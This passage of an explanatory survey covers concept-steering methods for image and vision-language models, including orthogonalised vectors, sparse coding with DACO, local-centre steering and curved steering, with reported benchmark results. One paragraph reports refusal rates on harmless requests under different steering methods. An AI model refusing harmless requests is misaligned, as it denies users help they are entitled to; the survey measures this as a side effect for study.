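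Turning two concept vectors away from each other by equal angles until they are orthogonal can approximately correct an overlap that comes from the data. Suppose again that the model's own directions for skis and snow are orthogonal and equally long, and that skis appear in 10% of pictures. The difference of means for skis then leans 39° towards snow, and the one for snow leans 26° towards skis. Turning both equally leaves each about 6° from its true direction, while projecting the snow vector away from the skis vector would leave both 39° off. But if the model's own directions overlap, making the vectors orthogonal introduces an error.

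Erogullari and colleagues made the vectors in two image classifiers nearly or completely orthogonal, and on average the vectors still detected concepts almost as well as before. Among face attributes, detection improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". Detection became much worse when α was too large.

The researchers also tested steering in an image-generating model. Neckties and moustaches often occur together in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Adding the original necktie vector sometimes produced moustaches and glasses as well. The corrected vector added only the necktie in the examples they show.

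A second test measured the damage from removing a concept. The researchers added a timestamp to 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so a classifier learned to use the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. They also made a white box more common in pictures with a timestamp. Subtracting the original timestamp vector made the classifier only slightly more robust to misleading timestamps and much less accurate on ordinary pictures. With the corrected vector, the classifier did well on both ordinary pictures and those with misleading timestamps.

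This is good evidence that the correction can reduce side effects when the overlap comes from correlated data. The method can also penalise chosen pairs of concepts more heavily, so a researcher could separate neckties from moustaches and leave related concepts mostly alone. The experiments did not include a vision-language model.

### Sparse coding over many concepts

Another approach, sparse coding, allows directions to overlap but avoids counting their shared component twice. Suppose the unit vectors for "kitchen knife" and "weapon" have a cosine of 0.6, and an activation contains one unit of "kitchen knife" and nothing else. Its dot product with "weapon" is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 units of the "weapon" vector would also reduce the activation's component along "kitchen knife" from 1 to 0.64. Sparse coding instead represents the activation with the few concepts that together best explain it.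 Here that would be "kitchen knife" alone, so removing "weapon" would change nothing.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*, apply this idea with about 15,000 concepts. They extract each concept's vector from matching pairs of images and captions, and a stronger model rates the concept as desirable or undesirable. One version solves for the sparse coefficients directly and subtracts the undesirable part. Their main method, DACO, initializes an SAE with the concept vectors, then removes the SAE's undesirable features and strengthens the desirable ones.

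The table gives two percentages for each method. The first is a safety score on attempts to obtain harmful answers, and the second is accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images.

| Model | No steering | Plain addition | Sparse coding | DACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 54.3 / 54.6 | 67.5 / 44.1 | 75.2 / 49.6 | 84.1 / 52.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion | 20.3 / 34.6 | 55.9 / 29.2 | 69.0 / 32.6 | 80.3 / 33.1 |
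| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 64.9 / 66.3 | 84.7 / 53.2 | 92.6 / 59.5 | 97.0 / 62.0 |

In all three models, both sparse methods improved safety more than plain addition did and reduced accuracy less. The refusal rate for harmless requests was 12% with sparse coding and 11% with DACO, compared with 18% with plain addition and 9% without steering. These results are useful measures of side effects in VLMs, but they don't show how much correcting for overlap helped, because the sparse methods also adjust the steering strength to each activation, which could explain much of their advantage.

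DACO does not force concepts apart, and related ones, such as kinds of food, remained close together in its dictionary. DACO used such clusters to label the SAE's features. The average absolute cosine between features was 0.014 to 0.022, close to the 0.013 expected for random directions in Qwen2.5-VL, but a few pairs could still overlap heavily.

### Moving towards a local centre

Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, give up the assumption that one direction works everywhere. They divide the activations at a layer into 8,192 neighbourhoods, each with its own centre and ten local directions. To steer towards a neighbourhood with centre μ, they replace each selected activation *h* with

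*h*′ = (1 − α)*h* + αμ

When α is between 0 and 1, the result lies on the line between the original activation and the centre, so it cannot overshoot the way adding a vector can.

The experiments used LLaVA-1.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, with outputs scored from 0 to 2 on a combined measure of fluency and whether the concept was present. In an early layer of LLaVA-1.5, steering image tokens towards visual concepts scored 1.31, compared with 0.23 for SAE directions and 0.09 for differences of means. Human raters judged 80 outputs from both models and gave median scores of 1.64, 0.31 and 0.30, respectively. Simply naming the concept in the prompt scored 1.43.

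The comparison with differences of means is less informative than it looks, because Kachko and colleagues computed those vectors from sentences, even when steering image tokens. Differences of means computed from images worked well in the earlier experiments on LLaVA-Next and on colour swaps.

The method also changes much more than the target concept, because only 20% of the original activation remains at α = 0.8. The tests with image tokens used a plain grey image, so there was little visual content to lose. Combining concepts would also be difficult, because moving halfway to one centre and then halfway to another leaves 25% of the original activation, 25% of the first centre and 50% of the second.

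Local centres preserve relations between concepts, including accidental ones. For example, if most pictures in a neighbourhood of skiing pictures show snow, the centre of that neighbourhood will also encode snow.

### Following a curve

Making the directions of neighbouring hues orthogonal would discard their order around the colour wheel. A curved steering path can preserve it.

Suppose four hues are evenly spaced around a circle, with red at (1, 0) and yellow at (0, 1). The straight path from red to yellow passes through (0.5, 0.5), inside the circle, while the path along the circle passes through orange at (0.71, 0.71). *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* found a similar difference between straight and curved paths for days of the week in a language model.

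In this 2026 study, a model answered questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along a curve fitted to the activations moved the model's answers through adjacent days, while steering along a straight line made them jump between non-adjacent days. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that the advantage of curved steering grows with the curvature on artificial curved surfaces.

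In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in FLUX.1, a text-to-image model. They generated images for five ordered values of a concept, such as hair from straight to coily, starting from the same random noise each time. The activations for the middle values did not lie on the straight line between those for the extremes.

Their method, KANSteer, assigns each activation a position *z* along a learned curve γ and adds

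γ(*z* + α) − γ(*z*)

If the curve is a straight line, γ(*z*) = *c* + *zw*, the added vector is α*w*, as in ordinary steering. If the curve bends, the added vector depends on the starting point.

In the fastest version of FLUX.1, a score for how well the change in the picture matched the change in the text rose from 0.108 with linear steering to 0.170 with the curve. FID, which measures the difference between two sets of images, fell from 47.9 to 28.6. The curve therefore gives better intermediate pictures, but it does not make concepts independent, and the side effects on other concepts can change along the curve.
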